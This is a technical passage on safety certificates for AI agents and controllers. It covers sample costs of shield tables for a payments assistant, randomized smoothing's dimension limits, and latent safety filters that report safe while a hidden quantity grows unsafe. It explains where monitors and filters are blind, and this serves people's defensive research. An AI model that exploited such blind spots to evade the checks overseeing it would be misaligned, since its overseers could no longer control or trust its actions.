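The error margin barely changes if the log grows this much. In Baheri and Wei's formula for β, the distance between the logged frequencies and the true probabilities, the number of rows appears only inside a logarithm. The union bound divides the accepted 5% chance of error among all the rows, so each row's limit must be more reliable, but this takes few extra samples. With two possible results per action, β rises only from 0.14 to 0.16. The last column of the table shows what happens if the company adds predicates without collecting more data.

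| Predicates | Rows | Logged actions at 1,000 per row | β with that log | β with only 320,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 320 | 320,000 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 640 | 640,000 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 2,560 | 2.56 million | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 10.24 million | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 10.5 million | 10.5 billion | 0.20 | No limit |

A β of 0.91 means a logged probability could be wrong by about 46 percentage points. With 20 predicates, the old log would have less than one record per 30 rows.

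These figures assume that the log covers all rows evenly, but real logs do not. If the payments assistant edits the address book in 1 episode out of 500 and then makes one payment, collecting 1,000 payments made after an edit takes about 500,000 episodes. Baheri and Wei required only 70% of an even share for each row, but even on their simple grid, an average of 1.5 of 200 rows fell short in the smaller datasets. The certificate stays valid when rows fall short, but the shield may have to forbid harmless actions.

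The number of possible results affects β much more, because β grows roughly with the square root of that number. Suppose engineers with ten predicates cannot say what an action might change, so they list all 1,024 abstract states as possible results. With 1,000 samples per row, β is 1.20 instead of 0.16, and returning to 0.16 takes about 56,000 samples per row. Knowing that a lookup can change only one predicate can therefore save more data than removing several predicates.

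Longer episodes are expensive too. Baheri and Wei prove that, if every relevant row has enough records, the certificate exceeds the true worst-case risk by at most the number of steps times the largest β. To keep the same limit on this excess when the episode doubles in length, β must halve, which takes four times as many samples per row. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives a related result for software that learns a nearly optimal policy by trial and error. The data it needs grow in proportion to

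S × A × H³ / ε²,

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the horizon and ε the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. Doubling the horizon multiplies this by eight, as much as adding three predicates.

### Structure that reduces the cost

Some rows need no data. An action with only one possible result, such as HALT, has no probabilities to estimate. Rows the agent cannot reach from its starting state do not affect the certificate for that state.

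Suppose four of the ten predicates record whether a payment request has been submitted, reviewed, signed and paid, and each stage requires the one before. These four predicates have 5 possible combinations instead of 16, so the table needs 5 × 64 × 10 = 3,200 rows. If four of the ten action types always have the same result from a given state, only 1,920 rows need data.

Independent groups of predicates can reduce the number of logged actions needed even further. Suppose five predicates describe payments and five describe customer records. If neither group affects the other, and chance events affect them separately, engineers can estimate two tables of 320 rows instead of one with 10,240. Each logged action provides a record for both tables, so 320,000 actions are again enough for 1,000 records per row. But the errors of the two tables add up. If each group has two possible results per action,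 matching the full table's accuracy takes about 870,000 actions, which is still about a twelfth of the 10.24 million that the full table needs.

*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) tested this idea on simulated problems, including aircraft collision avoidance. Learning one large table took 1,000,000 simulated runs to reach a certain performance guarantee. Learning separate tables and adding their errors took 300,000, and the paper's best method took 60,000.

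The best method combines uncertain probabilities more carefully. Suppose one event has a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and an independent event has a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying the limits separately for each outcome allows an 18% chance that both events happen together with a 14% chance that only the first does. But an 18% chance of both requires probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, which make the chance of only the first 42%. The impossible combination resembles the corners of Kezins and colleagues' boxes that perhaps no text can reach. Across seven problems, allowing such combinations made the guaranteed result 8% to 36% worse. Schnitzer and colleagues excluded most of them with a few linear constraints per product, and their results then matched the exact ones to the reported precision.

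The savings are valid only if the groups are independent. If one "synchronise" command updates both the address book and the customer records, a network failure can stop both updates at once. The separate tables would then underestimate how often the two fail together, and the certificate could be wrong no matter how much data the engineers collected.

### Randomized smoothing and the number of pixels

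Image classifiers provide an older example of a guarantee that weakens as the number of coordinates grows. Randomized smoothing makes a classifier more stable by adding random noise to many copies of an image, classifying each copy and returning the most common answer. A small change to the image shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the answers.

Let σ be the standard deviation of Gaussian noise added to each number in the image, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up. The answer cannot change if the attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance of less than

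r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In practice, p₁ comes from sampling and a Clopper-Pearson limit. *RRISE* (2026) puts the usual cost at up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, or more than 1,500 hours of GPU time for the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, 99.9% confidence supports a p₁ of only 99.993%, so the radius can never exceed about 3.8σ.

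The formula does not contain the number of coordinates, d, but the same radius covers a smaller change per coordinate as d grows. Changing every coordinate by t moves the image a distance of t√d, so a radius of r covers a change to every coordinate of at most r/√d. The small images in CIFAR-10 have 3,072 coordinates each, and ImageNet images have 150,528. On a brightness scale with 255 steps, a radius of 0.5 covers a change of 2.3 steps to every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image, but only a third of a step for an ImageNet image.

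Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that other kinds of noise do not avoid this problem. They considered attackers whose budget is an ℓₚ norm, a family of distance measures in which p = 2 is Euclidean distance and p = ∞ is the largest change to any coordinate. For p above 2, the largest radius that any method of this type can certify shrinks at least as fast as

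1 / d^(1/2 − 1/p).

The result applies when the noise in each coordinate is independent and has the same distribution, and the certificate uses only p₁ and p₂. The proof uses a classifier whose output depends only on the sum of the coordinates. If the attacker shifts each coordinate by t, the sum moves by d × t, but the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d, so a shift of around σ/√d per coordinate can change the answer. The certificate has to allow for this classifier because different classifiers can produce the same p₁ and p₂.

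More pixels can also make noise less harmful, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. This benefit offset the loss when Kumar and colleagues compared small and larger versions of the same CIFAR-10 images, but not between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the task also changes.

### What smoothing in fewer dimensions changed

Later methods add noise to fewer coordinates at once. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) splits each image into two halves of alternating pixels, smooths the halves separately and adds their votes. With the same noise and the same confidence in both halves, the certified Euclidean radius is √2 times larger. With standard training, the share of images that a model classified correctly with a certified radius of 0.5 rose from 42.4% to 50.2% on CIFAR-10 and from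 48.4% to 52.0% on ImageNet.

The 2021 bound on the Euclidean radius that Xia and colleagues cite is consistent with the formula for r. The bound has a factor of 1/√d, but it also contains the radius of a ball holding most of the noise, which grows as √d for a fixed σ, so the two effects cancel. The certified radius shrinks only if the total amount of noise stays fixed as the image grows, as in their illustration, where σ is 1/√d. Splitting the image therefore gives a useful constant improvement, but it does not remove the effect of dimension on attacks that change every pixel.

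*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) goes further and discards most directions in which images vary. For CIFAR-10, it keeps the 450 directions with the most variation and adds noise only to those. A change confined to the other 2,622 directions cannot affect the answer, however large it is. Changes in low-variation directions alone could fool an unprotected classifier, although they had to be about four times as large as unrestricted changes for similar success.

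The certified region's volume was 10¹²⁰² times larger than with ordinary smoothing, while accuracy fell by two percentage points. The ratio is so large mainly because volume multiplies across 3,072 dimensions, and the average gain per dimension is a factor of only about 2.5. In the directions that Pfrommer and colleagues kept, the certified radius was about the same as with ordinary smoothing.

All these certificates guarantee only that the classifier's answer will not change. If something important varies in a discarded direction, the classifier will give the same answer when it should give a different one.

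### A filter that always reports safe

Robots that plan from camera images often use an encoder, a learned program that compresses their observations into a shorter list of numbers. A latent safety filter classifies actions as safe or unsafe using only these numbers. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves that such a filter can indicate safety forever while the real system becomes more and more unsafe.

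Their example has two coordinates, and the encoder keeps only x₁. Let the true safety be

h = 1 − x₁ − x₂/2,

so that the system is safe while h is at least zero. Suppose x₁ stays at zero and the hidden coordinate x₂ grows exponentially from wherever it starts. If x₂ starts at exactly zero, h remains 1. If it starts at 0.01 and grows as 0.01 × eᵗ, h falls below zero after about 5.3 units of time and then keeps falling without limit.

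The encoder gives the same number in both cases, so the controller acts the same way. The filter's model predicts the future of x₁ perfectly, so checking the model for errors would reveal nothing. No monitor that uses only the compressed state and the controller's actions can tell the two cases apart, however much history it stores.

This failure occurs only if the hidden quantity leaves no trace in the compressed state, the quantity grows, and safety falls without limit as it grows. If the harm levels off, a conservative filter can assume the worst-case value and still give a valid certificate.

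The theorem is about continuous physical systems, but the payments assistant can have a similar problem. The mistranslated handbook rule checks the size of each payment but not the supplier's daily total, so that total can grow undetected. If the assistant can make at most 50 payments a day, the engineers can still guarantee the €500 daily limit without tracking the total by capping each unsigned payment at €10. But if the number of payments is unlimited, no positive cap on each one can guarantee the daily limit.

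### When a certificate transfers to the real system

Mootz and colleagues also give conditions under which a filter's certificate applies to the real system. Many real states can share one compressed state. Choose one of them as a reference, and let D be the largest amount by which true safety at any other reachable state in the group can fall below safety at the reference. The filter's score must not exceed the true safety of the reference state. Then

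true safety ≥ filter's score − D.

The score itself may be slightly wrong because the filter's model of the compressed state is imperfect. If the filter acts to keep its score above zero, the result is

true safety ≥ −(Lγ/α + D).

Here γ is the largest model error, L is how steeply the score changes with the compressed state, and α controls how quickly the filter lets the system approach the limit. Both terms must be finite. To guarantee safety, engineers have to raise the filter's threshold by the whole amount in brackets and check that the filter can still enforce the higher threshold.

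In a version of the two-coordinate example where x₂ settles instead of growing, the filter's score is 0.5 and D is 0.4, so true safety is at least 0.1. If x₂ settles more slowly, it can reach higher values and true safety can become negative, even though the score is still 0.5.

For linear systems whose visible part stays bounded, and under some technical conditions, Mootz and colleagues show exactly when a certificate transfers. It transfers with a finite margin if true safety does not depend on any hidden quantity that grows by itself. If safety does depend on one, no continuous certificate based on the compressed state exists. A different controller that uses only the compressed state would not help, because it would act the same way in the safe and unsafe cases.

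One experiment tested 60 learned encoders on a simulated cart that balances a pole while staying on a short track. Half of the encoders had extra training to make the cart's position recoverable from two numbers. The table shows the results.

| | Ordinary training | Extra training on cart position |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that stayed on the track | 29 of 30 encoders | 30 of 30 encoders |
| Typical estimate of D | 0.80 | 0.03 |
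| Average model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Encoders with a usable safety bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The encoders that supported a bound had, if anything, larger model error, so a small model error does not show that the representation keeps what matters. The figures for D come from samples, so they can be used to compare encoders but not to certify any of them. Nearly all the encoders kept the cart on the track, so they differ in what the theorem can show about them rather than in how often the cart crashed.

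### Twenty useful numbers and 192 less useful ones

Keeping more numbers does not necessarily help. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested filters for a ball moving through a maze with a randomly placed block. One filter used the 192 numbers the robot's planner had learned for predicting motion. Another used 20 numbers from a separate encoder trained only to recognise danger. Both had conformal thresholds with a target miss rate of 2%.

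| | Planner's 192 numbers | Safety encoder's 20 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All hazards missed | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block missed | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 72% |

The block was visible in the images, but the planner's encoder had discarded it. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the filter with 192 numbers never distinguished the dangerous scene from the safe one, while the filter with 20 numbers did in 86% of pairs. The conformal guarantee held for both filters because it averages over all hazards, most of which involved walls.

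However, 6% of runs with the smaller representation ended in contact with a wall, compared with 1% with the planner's representation and 37% without a filter. A filter given the complete state, including the block's exact position, refused more safe actions than the one with 20 numbers (25.9%), so a classifier can have the right information and still use it badly.

Mootz and colleagues also measured what share of safe actions a simple filter must refuse under each representation. They grouped similar situations into cells and required one decision per cell. A filter that allows no logged hazard must therefore refuse every action in a cell that contains one, including the safe actions. With 100 groups of similar compressed states, at least 96% of safe actions shared a cell with a hazard under the planner's representation, compared with 44% to 46% under the safety encoder's.

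A shield's table works the same way, because it makes one decision for each abstract state and action type. Adding a predicate splits the table's cells, which can reduce this overlap in the logged data but never increase it. If engineers keep splitting until each cell contains one record, the overlap disappears, but this provides no evidence about future actions.

### When to add a check

Suppose one row of the payments shield has 1,000 logged payments, of which 10 caused harm. The shield can either allow all 1,000 payments, with a 1% risk of harm, or block them all. If all 10 harmful payments were among 100 to unconfirmed accounts, adding the predicate "the supplier has confirmed the account" lets the shield block those 100 and allow the other 900. The error margin for the 900 is slightly wider than before, but the benefit of separating safe payments from harmful ones outweighs this.

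A predicate for whether the payment falls on a Tuesday would probably not separate safe payments from unsafe ones. If a fifth of the payments fall on Tuesdays, the Tuesday row has only 200 records and its β more than doubles. The certificate is still valid but looser, and the shield may have to forbid more actions.

Leaving out "the agent has edited the address book" is different because it can make the certificate false, as the earlier example of a hijacked model showed. More logs of the old behaviour would only narrow the margin around the wrong probability. The test that detected Baheri and Wei's deleted predicate cannot prove that nothing is missing.

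Adding an exact check to a gate with proved rules requires no samples, but it adds code to verify and another rule that someone could write incorrectly. If the extra check can only block actions, it cannot let through an action that the other checks would have stopped, but its false blocks add to theirs. Twenty such checks that each wrongly stop 1% of legitimate payments could together stop up to 20%. If a payment needs to pass only one of the checks, the bad payments that each check misses add up instead.

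Engineers who don't have data for every relevant fact can sometimes replace one with a margin, such as the €10 cap used instead of a daily total. To do this, they need a known limit on how much harm leaving out the fact can cause. Otherwise, they have to track the fact or forbid the actions that depend on it.
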